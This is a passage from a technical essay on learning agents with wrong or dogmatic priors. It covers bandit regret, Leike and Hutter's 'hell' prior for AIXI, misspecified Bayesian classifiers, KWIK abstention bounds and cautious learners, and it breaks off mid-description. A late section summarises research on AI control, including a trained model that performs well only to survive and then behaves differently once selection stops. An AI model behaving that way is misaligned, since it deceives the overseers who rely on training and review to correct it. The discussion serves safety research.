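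Liu and Li also simulated the problem with a gap of 0.05 between the two arms' chances of paying off. For each of several values of p between 0.001 and 0.1, they ran 2,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds. Average regret rose almost in proportion to √(1/p), with both two and five hypotheses. The relation must break down for much smaller p, because regret cannot exceed 500 over 10,000 rounds with this gap. At p = 10⁻⁶, the agent would try the better arm at all in only about 1% of runs, and its average regret would be nearly 500.

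Liu and Li find that the regret bound of EXP4, a bandit relative of the weighted-majority method, depends on the prior in the same way as Thompson sampling's, up to logarithmic factors. The prior can also help when it gives the truth a large weight p. The worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is then on the order of √((1−p)T), which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

### Actions that hide the evidence

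A Thompson sampler always has some chance of trying the better arm, but an agent that takes the action with the highest expected payoff may never try it.

Suppose an agent knows that one arm pays 0.5 in every round. The other arm really pays 0.9, but the agent gives credence c to the hypothesis that it pays 0.4, and 1−c to the truth. It expects the second arm to pay

$$0.4\,c+0.9\,(1-c)=0.9-0.5\,c,$$

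which is less than 0.5 whenever c is above 0.8. If the agent considers only the current round, it chooses the first arm. That arm pays 0.5 under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing, its credence stays where it was, and it makes the same choice in the next round. It loses 0.4 a round forever.

This agent can be only 81% sure of the wrong hypothesis and still never recover, because the evidence per round, D, is zero for the only action it takes. The coin learner, by contrast, recovered from odds of 10¹² to one.

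Planning ahead helps a moderately confident agent. If the payoffs are fixed amounts, the agent learns from a single try whether its hypothesis is right. Trying lowers its expected payoff now by 0.5c − 0.4, but gives it a 1 − c chance of earning an extra 0.4 in every later round. Whether the try is worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain.

| Credence that the second arm pays 0.4 | Later rounds needed to make one try worthwhile |
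|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 24 |
| 0.999 | 249 |
| 0.999999 | about 250,000 |

By the agent's own reckoning, experimenting is worthwhile only if at least roughly 1/(4(1−c)) rounds remain. This threshold grows in proportion to the odds, not to their logarithm. An agent with 200,000 rounds left and odds of a million to one therefore doesn't experiment, and it loses 0.4 in every round.

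### A prior that enforces any policy

In the two-armed example, a patient enough agent eventually finds a try worthwhile. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a prior under which patience does not help. The paper studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which chooses its actions to maximise expected reward over its whole future, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite. AIXI's prior is *universal*, meaning that it gives every computable environment positive weight. If the true environment is computable, it therefore has some credence from the start, and the agent obeys Cromwell's rule.

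A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. Its *value* is the average discounted future reward the agent expects from it, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter prove in five steps that, for any computable policy π and any small number ε above zero, some universal prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as the value of π stays above ε. They call this prior the *dogmatic prior*.

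1. Start with any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does, as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays a reward of zero from then on. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
2. Form a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.
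3. Suppose the agent has followed π so far. The two components gave everything it has seen the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. The credence in ν is 1/(1+ε), as it was before the first observation.
4. Compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, both components promise the same value, which by assumption is above ε. If it departs, it expects nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ:

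$$V(\text{depart})\le\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1<\varepsilon<V(\text{follow }\pi).$$

5. The agent therefore takes the action that π prescribes, and step 3 applies again in the next round.

If ε is one in a million, the agent gives odds of a million to one that disobedience leads to hell. Those odds never change, even after a billion rounds, because only a departure from π could provide evidence about what follows a departure. Looking further ahead does not change how departing compares with obeying, since the agent expects to lose all future reward if it departs.

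The agent can be much less confident in ν and still follow π. If it expects π to earn more than half of the maximum reward, ε can be 0.5, and the credence in ν is then only two thirds. π can be almost any computable policy, including one that sits still. Leike and Hutter also show that, with a suitable prior, the agent's total discounted reward in any environment is within ε of what π would earn there.

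The agent's credences within ξ still shift as usual, so it comes to predict the results of its own actions with few errors, much as Solomonoff's bound guarantees for passive prediction. But as Leike and Hutter point out, it does not learn the value of actions it never takes. Its count of mistakes can therefore be small by the first criterion, a wrong prediction, but infinite by the second, an action worse than the best available one.

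### Agents who confirm their own theory

People can be in the same position without any artificial prior. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) modelled agents who act on their beliefs about cause and effect and revise them based on what they observe. They define a *steady state* as a belief and an action, where the action is optimal given the belief and its results never change the belief.

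One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise without it. The tribe expects a payoff of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. Every morning the sun rises, as the tribe's theory predicts. A single morning without the ritual would refute the theory, but anyone who believes the theory has no reason to skip the ritual.

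In their second example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the number of snakes to fall. Local people breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number rises. Like the tribe, the governor starts with zero credence in the true model, but abandons the bounty after one failure.

Halpern and colleagues also give each agent a set of fallback beliefs, which it adopts if it sees something that its current beliefs rule out. This makes both revisions possible, although they seem to contradict the claim that a credence of zero can never recover. With these fallback beliefs, the governor and the tribe are equally certain and equally able to learn. But the governor makes only one mistake, because the governor's favoured action happened to test the governor's theory, while the tribe repeats the same mistake every day.

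Halpern and colleagues prove that if there is no randomness and the agent starts with some credence in the true model, its behaviour always reaches a steady state. The result doesn't guarantee that this steady state is a good one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several agents that learn about one another. If each agent's hypotheses include the truth about the others, the agents' predictions become accurate and their behaviour then approaches an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

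### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues use the term "grain of truth" for the requirement that the hypotheses include the truth, and describe it as hard to meet. An agent that predicts other agents has to consider hypotheses in which those agents are also predicting it, and ordinary sets do not contain such hypotheses.

A Bayesian learner that passively observes independent data settles on the least wrong of its hypotheses if none of them is true, as the coin learner in the first section did when the true bias was not among its hypotheses. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, trace this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk.

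With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner may not even find the least wrong one. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, studied classifiers, which are rules that label each case 0 or 1. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so they made the common assumption that each classifier errs at random, at a constant rate that the learner estimates from the data. They constructed a problem in which this assumption is false because some cases are harder than others.

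In one instance of their construction, a good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and there are infinitely many bad classifiers. Each bad classifier is right in the easy cases and guesses at random in the hard ones, which make up 70% of all cases, so it is wrong 35% of the time.

After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard. The probability that a given bad classifier has guessed all of those correctly is about 2^(−0.7m), so among the first 2^(0.7m) bad classifiers there is probably one with a perfect record. The prior gives the k-th classifier a weight of roughly 1/k, which penalizes the lucky one by about 0.70 bits per example. The good classifier's errors penalize it by 0.72 bits per example, the entropy of a 20% error rate. The lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior weight, and its advantage grows with more data. It will guess the next hard cases no better than before, but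 by the time it fails, another classifier further down the list has a perfect record.

A MAP learner is therefore wrong 35% of the time, instead of 20%, at every large sample size. A full Bayesian average does better, but in a variant of the problem its error rate can still reach almost 26% when the best classifier's is 20%. At that rate, it makes nearly 600 extra mistakes in every 10,000 rounds, however long it runs.

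Even if the good classifier starts with a prior weight of 99%, or any other value below 1, the learner still abandons the best hypothesis it has and never returns to it. This differs from the two previous sections, which covered how long a learner takes to leave a wrong hypothesis.

Grünwald and Langford also found that if the best classifier has error rate μ, the Bayesian average's long-run error rate is at most the entropy of μ in bits. When μ is 1%, that limit is about 8%. The permanent failure also requires an infinite set of classifiers. With n classifiers, they predict poor performance only while there are fewer than about log₂ n examples, which is 20 for a million classifiers.

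Another learning rule succeeds on the same problem with the same prior. It chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of its observed error rate and a penalty,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln m}{2m}},$$

where P is the classifier's prior weight. For the lucky classifier the penalty is about 0.49 in large samples, while the good classifier's score approaches 0.20. The data are sufficient to find the best classifier, so the fault lies in how the Bayesian learner uses them.

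### Evidence that counts against the truth

Turing's remark in the first section, that evidence cannot on average count against a true hypothesis, assumes that the learner computes its likelihoods correctly. Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, studied an agent who computes them incorrectly because it is wrong about how long actions take to have an effect. A manager makes this error when judging this month's policy by the results of last month's policy.

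In the example, the outcome depends on the previous action, but the agent attributes it to the current one. The agent considers three hypotheses about what each action does, including the true one. Every outcome is informative, whichever action the agent takes.

Under the true hypothesis, action 0 usually leads to outcome A and action 1 usually leads to outcome B. Only a rare third outcome gives a reward, and it is twice as likely after action 0 as after action 1. Under the first wrong hypothesis, A is more common than B whatever the agent does, and action 1 is better. Under the second, B is more common and action 0 is better. When the agent repeats action 0, it sees A many times, which supports the first wrong hypothesis, so it switches to action 1. It then usually sees B, which supports the second, so it switches back.

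When the agent repeats an action, its mistake about timing is harmless, and the usual outcome favours the true hypothesis. When it switches, it attributes the old action's outcome to the new action, where the true hypothesis makes that outcome very unlikely. If the rare outcomes have probabilities of 1% or 2%, a typical repeated round favours the true hypothesis over each wrong one by 0.4 or 1.1 nats, while a typical switch counts against it by 3.5 or 4.2 nats. The agent switches about every third round, so its updates lower the odds of the true hypothesis on average.

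Li and Pei prove that if the agent gives the truth a small enough prior weight, its credence in the truth will probably stay low in every period. In this example, the agent takes the worse action about half the time in the long run. In other examples, the share of periods in which it takes the best action can be arbitrarily close to zero. The prior weight can therefore determine whether the agent ever learns the truth, whereas a smaller weight only delayed the coin learner's switch.

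The failure is not certain, because there is always some chance that early observations raise the agent's credence in the truth so far that it stops switching actions. After that, its mistake about timing no longer matters. Li and Pei show that if the agent settles on one action forever, that action must be the best one.

### How far exploration and better priors help

Leike and Hutter themselves attribute results of this kind to a lack of exploration, and they suggest ways for an agent to explore more. Two of these are an extra exploration rule and optimism, which means acting on favourable hypotheses until the evidence refutes them.

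In the two-armed example, suppose the second arm now pays 1 with a probability of 0.9, while the wrong hypothesis gives it a probability of 0.4, so that each try provides 0.55 nats of evidence on average. If the agent tries this arm in 1% of rounds whatever it believes, it needs about 23 tries, or some 2,300 rounds, to recover from odds of a million to one. From odds of 10¹² to one, it needs about 4,800 rounds. The number of rounds again grows with the logarithm of the odds, but it is multiplied by 100 because only one round in a hundred is informative.

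If the agent explores at that rate forever, its total loss grows without limit, because even after it prefers the better arm, its random tries of the worse one lose an average of 0.004 a round. If it instead explores with probability 1/t in round t, it explores less as time passes but needs several billion rounds to collect 23 tries. Exploration helps an agent that starts nearly certain only if it does not depend on the agent's confidence. If such an agent explored only until it was sure enough, it would stop in the first round and never explore.

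The dogmatic prior is a clear case. If disobedience does not lead to hell, one random departure is enough to refute ν completely, because the first reward above zero afterward contradicts it. But the agent calculates that departing is the worst action available, and if ν were true, the agent would lose all future reward by departing.

Halpern and colleagues propose a milder fix, in which the agent suspects that its theory is incomplete. It assigns each action some probability of producing a surprise, and it assigns surprises a value. They note that a possible surprise attracts the agent only when the known payoffs are low, so a tribe that is satisfied with the sun rising would still perform the ritual. Similarly, AIXI with a dogmatic prior disobeys only when it expects very little reward from obeying.

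Methods that explore in proportion to the agent's uncertainty need an accurate estimate of that uncertainty. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) run a form of Thompson sampling with a sequence model, which predicts the next outcome from earlier ones. The agent generates a complete imagined future for each action and chooses the action whose future is best. They prove that the model's prediction error sets an upper bound on the agent's average regret. If the agent imagines only the next outcome, its regret can grow in proportion to time, because it cannot tell which uncertainty an observation would resolve. For example, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side give the same probabilities for the next toss, but one toss resolves all the uncertainty about the second coin and none about the first.

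However, their guarantee is an average over problems, and a nearly certain agent does badly in the problems it considered very unlikely. Liu and Li state that the regret when a particular hypothesis is true is at most the average regret divided by that hypothesis's prior weight. If the prior weight is one in a million, the guarantee is a million times weaker.

More exploration can do harm. The agent with the wrong time lag already sees informative outcomes in every round, and it makes mistakes because it switches actions too often. Each random try of another action would add two more switches.

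One remedy for a missing truth is to add more hypotheses. Grünwald and Langford consider a prior over all possible classifiers and all the ways errors might depend on the case. This would include the truth, but they expect that the learner might need far more data. Bervoets and colleagues improve the predictions without adding hypotheses. Their learner moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer after each observation, and the steps get smaller over time. They prove that its predictions approach the best *mixture* of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's approach the best single one. In one of their examples, each of three hypotheses gives a different outcome a probability of 1/5 and the other two outcomes 2/5 each. The truth gives all three outcomes 1/3, which is the average of the hypotheses, so the slow learner's predictions approach the truth and the Bayesian's cannot. A learner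 that instead raises every likelihood to the same power below 1 ends up where the Bayesian does, so caution alone does not explain the improvement.

Another of Grünwald and Langford's examples shows that better probabilities do not always lead to better decisions. In each case, one of three classifiers, chosen at random, is right. The other two give the same answer as each other, which is right half the time, so each classifier is wrong in a third of cases. The best mixture weights the three equally and predicts the labels with better probabilities than any one of them, largely because the classifiers are always right when all three agree. But when they split two to one, the majority is wrong, and the mixture follows it. This happens in half of all cases, so a learner that approached this mixture would decide no better than a coin toss.

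The remaining advice is to choose a better prior, but it is hard to say what would make a prior better for a universal agent. The agent's prior depends on a choice of reference computer, which determines which environments count as simple. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing it alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out any similar guarantee for actions, and they report that nobody has found a natural reference computer.

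## Saying "I don't know" instead of erring

The learners so far had to answer in every round, so their false beliefs led to mistakes. A learner that may abstain can ignore its credences and predict only when its observations rule out every other answer, saying "I don't know" otherwise. If the truth is among its hypotheses and the answers it sees are noise-free, it never makes a mistake, however little credence it gives the truth. However, it may have to abstain nearly as many times as it has hypotheses.

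*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) motivates the idea with an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network and wants the route with the lowest cost out of three. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three features. The agent knows the features but not the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the route with the fewest links and finds that it costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit everything it has seen, and under those weights each of the other routes would cost 14. An agent that adopts this estimate takes the first route forever, although one of the others costs only 12.

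Like the two-armed agent of the previous section, this agent never takes the action that would correct it. Li and colleagues propose an agent that tracks which costs its observations determine. The cheapest route includes links whose features are not a combination of those of links the agent has already travelled, so it cannot infer their costs. It provisionally assumes that each such cost is zero, which makes the route worth trying. With d features, it takes a worse route at most d times, because each such trip reveals a cost that earlier trips did not determine.

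### What KWIK requires

In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, an adversary picks the true function from the learner's list of hypotheses and then presents inputs one at a time. The learner either predicts the output or abstains, and it observes the output only if it abstains. A run fails if any prediction is wrong or, for numerical outputs, off by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of failure must not exceed a chosen limit δ. The learner's *KWIK bound* is the largest number of abstentions it can need in a run of any length.

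A learner that meets the requirement loses nothing by not seeing the output after a prediction, because it already knows what the output is. But under the same rule, the nearly certain coin learner from the first section would predict tails in every round, never see a toss, and so never revise its wrong hypothesis.

Li and colleagues give a simple method, the *enumeration algorithm*, for a finite list of hypotheses and noise-free answers. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same output for a new input, the learner predicts that output, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If any two disagree, it abstains, sees the answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of |H| hypotheses leads to at most |H|−1 abstentions.

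In one example, a bar has n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another particular customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 customers there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner abstains at most 379 times before he can always predict whether there will be a fight. An owner who used the halving algorithm instead would make at most eight mistakes.

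This argument doesn't depend on the learner's credences. A learner that gives 99.9999% to a single hypothesis abstains on the same inputs as one that spreads its credence evenly over the same list, because a surviving hypothesis can prevent a prediction whether its credence is 10⁻¹² or one half. A badly wrong prior therefore does as well as an accurate one. The learner in the second section, with one 99% favourite and a thousand alternatives, makes fewer than 0.2 mistakes on average if its credences are accurate. Under KWIK, it might abstain a thousand times even when the favourite is true.

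### One mistake or a million abstentions

Any KWIK learner can become an ordinary learner by guessing whenever it would have abstained, and its bound on abstentions then becomes a bound on mistakes. Converting in the other direction can require many more abstentions than the ordinary learner makes mistakes. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* gives an example in which exactly one of N inputs is positive. An ordinary learner can predict "negative" every time until it is wrong, and that single mistake reveals the positive input. A KWIK learner has to abstain on every new input until the positive one appears, which in the worst case means N−1 abstentions, or 1,048,575 when N is 2²⁰.

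If the learner has equal credence in every hypothesis, it thinks the probability that the first input is the positive one is less than one in a million, but KWIK still forbids it to answer "negative". Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, calls this demand for certainty excessively strong. In this example, the demand is justified only if one mistake is worse than about a million abstentions, as it might be for an agent that can ask a mentor before taking a step it cannot undo.

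The gap also appears in less artificial classes. Li and colleagues consider rules that require several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. An ordinary learner makes at most n+1 mistakes on such rules, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

### Allowing a few mistakes

A learner that may make even one mistake needs far fewer abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make at most k mistakes and show it the right answer in every round. For k = 1, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses support each answer. It predicts the majority answer if fewer than √|H| hypotheses support the other one, and abstains otherwise.

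Each abstention before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| of them. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √|H| members, and the enumeration algorithm can finish with fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|, or 2,000 for a million hypotheses, where the enumeration algorithm alone might need 999,999. Repeating the argument for k mistakes gives at most

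$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

abstentions.

The method comes from a well-known puzzle in which someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a 100-floor building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the person has to go up one floor at a time. With two, the person can drop the first egg from floors 14, 27, 39 and so on, in steps that shrink by one. When it breaks, the person uses the second egg to test the floors above the last safe drop one by one. This takes at most 14 drops, close to √(2×100). For the learner, a drop corresponds to an abstention and a broken egg to a mistake. Each mistake uses up part of a fixed supply but leaves few candidates. A learner that may make k mistakes has k+1 eggs, because it can still finish with the one-by-one search after its last allowed mistake. By adjusting its threshold, it can reduce 2√|H| to about √(2|H|).

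Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact optimum for any class of hypotheses. They extend Littlestone's tree so that each node also fixes the answer the adversary reveals if the learner abstains. The *extended dimension* for k is the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that the adversary can force on a deterministic learner that never makes more than k mistakes. Their algorithm achieves this optimum by computing the largest extended dimension that could remain after each possible response, including abstention, and choosing the response with the smallest result.

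For n possible cut-off points on a line, the extended dimension is the largest t for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le n.$$

No class with n hypotheses has a higher one, so the last column of this table applies to any list of a million.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, by Sayedi and colleagues' bound | Mistakes and abstentions together, exact worst case for a million cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
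| 0 | 999,999 (enumeration) | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 0 (majority vote) | 19 |

Almost all of KWIK's abstentions therefore come from requiring zero mistakes. Allowing one mistake eliminates more than 998,000 abstentions, while raising the limit from three to five eliminates only 39.

These general methods must examine every hypothesis, which is impractical for long lists, but Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for particular classes of hypotheses. Suppose some of n ingredients cause an allergic reaction, and the learner must predict whether a given meal will. It knows the answer if the meal contains a proven culprit or only proven harmless ingredients. Otherwise, it abstains if exactly one ingredient is unsettled, and predicts a reaction if two or more are. Each abstention settles one ingredient and each mistake shows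 that at least two are harmless, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n−2M times. A learner that can't abstain may make n mistakes, so this one does better whenever an abstention is less harmful than a mistake.

### Inputs that an adversary injects

These methods fail when a cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, because no finite number of permitted mistakes keeps the abstentions finite. Cut-offs are easy to learn, however, when inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In 2023, Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed a model between these two cases. Over T rounds, some inputs are *clean*, meaning independent draws from a distribution μ, and an adversary can inject any number of others. The true function labels every input, and the learner never finds out which were clean.

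A mistake counts against the learner in any round, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean, in which case it is called a *false abstention*. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, explains that if false abstentions did not count, a learner could avoid all errors by always abstaining. If every abstention counted, the penalty would grow with the number of injected inputs, which has no limit. Because the score depends on which inputs were clean, the learner cannot calculate it.

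The best achievable rates depend on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs to which the hypotheses can give every possible combination of answers. For cut-offs, d is 1.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove that a learner that does not know μ faces a trade-off between mistakes and false abstentions. Even for some classes with d = 1, for any α between 0 and 1 and any learner, there is an adversary against which the expected number of mistakes is at least T^α/32 or the expected number of false abstentions is at least T^(1−α)/2. If a learner always keeps one count to a small power of T, the other can therefore grow to a large power of T.

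The argument is similar to the example with one positive input. Suppose the adversary prepares L blocks of about T/L inputs each and hides a new positive input in each block. A learner that always predicts should expect on the order of one mistake per block, or L in total. Only one block is clean, but the learner can't tell which. If it always abstains, only its abstentions in the clean block count as false, which is about T/L. With L = T^α, the learner therefore makes on the order of T^α mistakes if it always predicts, or T^(1−α) false abstentions if it always abstains.

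For any finite d, Yu and Blanchard gave an algorithm with on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, up to logarithms and a factor of d², T^(1−α) false abstentions. Balancing the two gives about T^(3/4) of each. For adversaries that choose their injections in advance, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, gave a learner that makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) false abstentions, and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Balancing these gives a total of order √(dT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million rounds and d = 1 this is about 1,000, compared with about 32,000 for the earlier algorithm.

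A learner that knows μ does much better. In the example with blocks, it would recognize the clean one and abstain in all the others for free. Blanchard and colleagues measure how much the surviving hypotheses V can still disagree about clean inputs by

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{j=0}^{d}\beta^{\,j}\rho_j(V),$$

where ρⱼ(V) is the probability that V can give every combination of answers to j fresh draws from μ, and β is a positive number that the learner chooses. For each input, the learner calculates Θ for the survivors that answer 0 and for those that answer 1. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the answer with the larger value.

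The mistake bound then follows much as it did for weighted majority. Θ starts at no more than (1+β)^d, each mistake reduces it to at most three quarters of its value, and it cannot fall below 1 while the truth survives. On a clean input, the probability that both values are large enough to cause an abstention is at most 2/β. Therefore

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected false abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

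With β = T, the number of mistakes is of order d log T, and the learner makes at most two false abstentions in expectation. For a million rounds and d = 1, it makes at most 48 mistakes. The mistake bound holds even if the adversary reacts to the learner's actions.

When μ is unknown and the adversary can react, Blanchard and colleagues achieve nearly the same trade-off for structured classes such as linear classifiers. Their results do not answer Yu and Blanchard's earlier question of whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable in this case.

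### When the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that some hypothesis on the list gives every right answer. If none does, the surviving hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer, and a KWIK learner then predicts it. With two possible answers, the enumeration algorithm cannot detect the problem. It receives an answer only after abstaining, and it abstains only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them matches the answer and survives. Eventually the survivors agree on every input that arrives, and the algorithm keeps predicting without ever receiving another answer.

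Abstaining therefore protects an agent whose prior gives the truth very little weight, but not one whose prior gives it none. When the truth is missing from the list of hypotheses, Li and colleagues' definition still limits how often the agent may abstain but no longer requires its predictions to be accurate. They left this case as an open problem.

Zhang and Chaudhuri study a mild case, in which the best hypothesis is wrong on at most r inputs. They show that a learner that must make fewer than r mistakes may have to abstain without limit, even when there is only one hypothesis. The adversary keeps presenting new inputs. If the learner predicts, the adversary makes that input an exception. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the hypothesis's answer and saves the exception for later. Once the learner has made all the mistakes it is allowed, it has to abstain on every new input.

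If the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least r, the total of mistakes and abstentions is finite again for a finite list. It is at most

$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-r)},$$

where e is about 2.72. For a million hypotheses and ten exceptions, the limit is about 30 million if the learner may make ten mistakes, but only about 435 if it may make 15. The learner also has to know r in advance, or at least a limit on it, to choose k sensibly. A learner that is nearly certain of its list is likely to set r too low.

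Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow a learner with numerical outputs some error when no hypothesis fits exactly. An agent that models its environment with such a learner can still learn to act efficiently. But they find that learning can be substantially slower than under the original definition, even in simple problems.

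A learner that always abstains never errs, but it is useless. An owner who never says whether there will be a fight is no better off than one who has learned nothing.

### Noise and the price of abstaining

The demand for perfect predictions is less rigid than it looks, because KWIK permits a small probability of failure. Li and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a coin's probability of heads to within a tolerance τ by abstaining for

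$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

tosses and then predicting the observed frequency. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of one in a million, this takes about 725 tosses.

A learner that knows the probability is either 0.4 or 0.6 needs fewer tosses. It can abstain until one side leads by 35, which takes about 175 tosses on average, and it then picks the wrong hypothesis less than one time in a million. The wrongly confident learner of the first section needed just as many tosses to switch, but it predicted the less likely side on every one. The abstaining learner avoids those mistakes and does equally well whichever hypothesis is true.

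Noise can considerably increase the number of times an agent must say "I don't know." For a weighted sum of d features, the KWIK bound on that number is d without noise, but Li and colleagues give a bound that grows roughly as d³/τ⁴ with noise.

Another reply is to treat abstention as an action with a price. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, charge 1 for a mistake and c for an abstention, with c below 1/2, the average cost of a random guess. Their learner weights N experts by their past errors, much as in weighted majority, so none of them has to be perfect. It abstains with a probability equal to twice the minority's share of the weight, and otherwise predicts the majority's answer. Its expected regret relative to the best expert is at most

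$$\frac{\ln N}{2(1-2c)},$$

however long the run. For a million experts, this is 13.8 if c is 0.25 and about 345 if c is 0.49. Without abstention, the best possible guarantee grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

This method uses credences again. If the best expert starts with weight w instead of an equal share, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the same proof. A nearly certain learner also rarely abstains when it most needs to. Suppose c is 0.25, one expert is always right and starts with a weight of one in a million, and another is always wrong and has the rest. In the first round, the learner abstains with a probability of two in a million. Over the whole run, it makes about 13 mistakes and abstains only three times on average, with most abstentions occurring when the two experts have similar weights. The number of mistakes is again logarithmic in 1/w, but abstention has prevented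 hardly any of them.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy assume that the learner sees the right answer even when it abstains. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (2017), by Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, studies the case where abstaining hides the answer, as when a voice assistant asks the user to rephrase a question. Their regret bound for K experts is √(2(c²+1)T ln K), which grows with the number of rounds, T.

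In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) object that KWIK expects a learner to eventually stop abstaining. A small device that sends difficult cases to a server may always need to do so, because no rule it can run is always right. Their learner chooses among N classifiers that may themselves abstain. One of these always abstains, so at least one classifier never errs, even if none gives every right answer. They compare the learner with the error-free classifier that abstains least. Over T rounds, they show, the learner can make on the order of T^μ mistakes with T^(1−μ) excess abstentions, up to factors that depend on N, where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

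The learner sees the right answer only when it abstains. If all surviving classifiers give the same response to an input, the learner gives that response too. If they disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability p and otherwise predicts what one of them predicts. It discards any classifier it has seen to be wrong. If p is 1%, a classifier makes about 100 errors on average before the learner catches one, no matter how confident the learner was in it.

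## When a single mistake cannot be undone

A bound on the number of mistakes is useful only if the learner survives them. A bound of 19 mistakes over an unlimited run is excellent for a spam filter but useless for an autopilot if the first mistake is a crash. Researchers have designed *cautious learners* for such cases, which act as if the worst plausible hypothesis were true or ask for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. A KWIK learner treats every hypothesis that fits the data as plausible, whatever its credence. Several cautious learners instead require a minimum credence, so near-certainty in a wrong hypothesis can make them ignore the true one.

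### When the mistakes come

As Littlestone pointed out, a mistake bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. *Handling adversarial errors* (Christiano, 2016) explains why this matters for controlling an AI system. Some features of the world may be missing from the training data, and the system's ignorance of them does no harm until they turn up, perhaps at the worst possible moment. Christiano knows of no good assumption that would rule this out, so he would rather build systems that can withstand a few errors at the worst possible times.

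Each mistake counted in the bound can correspond to many bad decisions, because the learner improves only when someone corrects it. If people review a random 1% of its decisions, a bound of ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

The ratio can be much worse. Christiano imagines asking an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until a single number is left, which a person can check. Suppose the AI wrongly believes that 1 is prime and is otherwise right. Its answer about the whole range is wrong, but the check reaches the number 1 on average once in 8,000 attempts. The AI therefore gives about 8,000 wrong answers before anyone corrects the belief.

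Christiano also describes two ways in which errors might come at the worst time, though he calls both outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only to survive, and that behaves differently once the selection stops. Or a Bayesian learner might give weight to the hypothesis that its world is a simulation, and that the operators will change the simulation at some critical moment. Until then, that hypothesis predicts as well as the truth, so no evidence counts against it. Each time such a prediction fails, the learner gives the hypothesis less weight, so a learner that gives the truth reasonable weight can make only a limited number of these mistakes, which is reassuring only if its users can survive each one.

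### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never resets. The agent has a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and the truth is on the list. In each round, it does the following:
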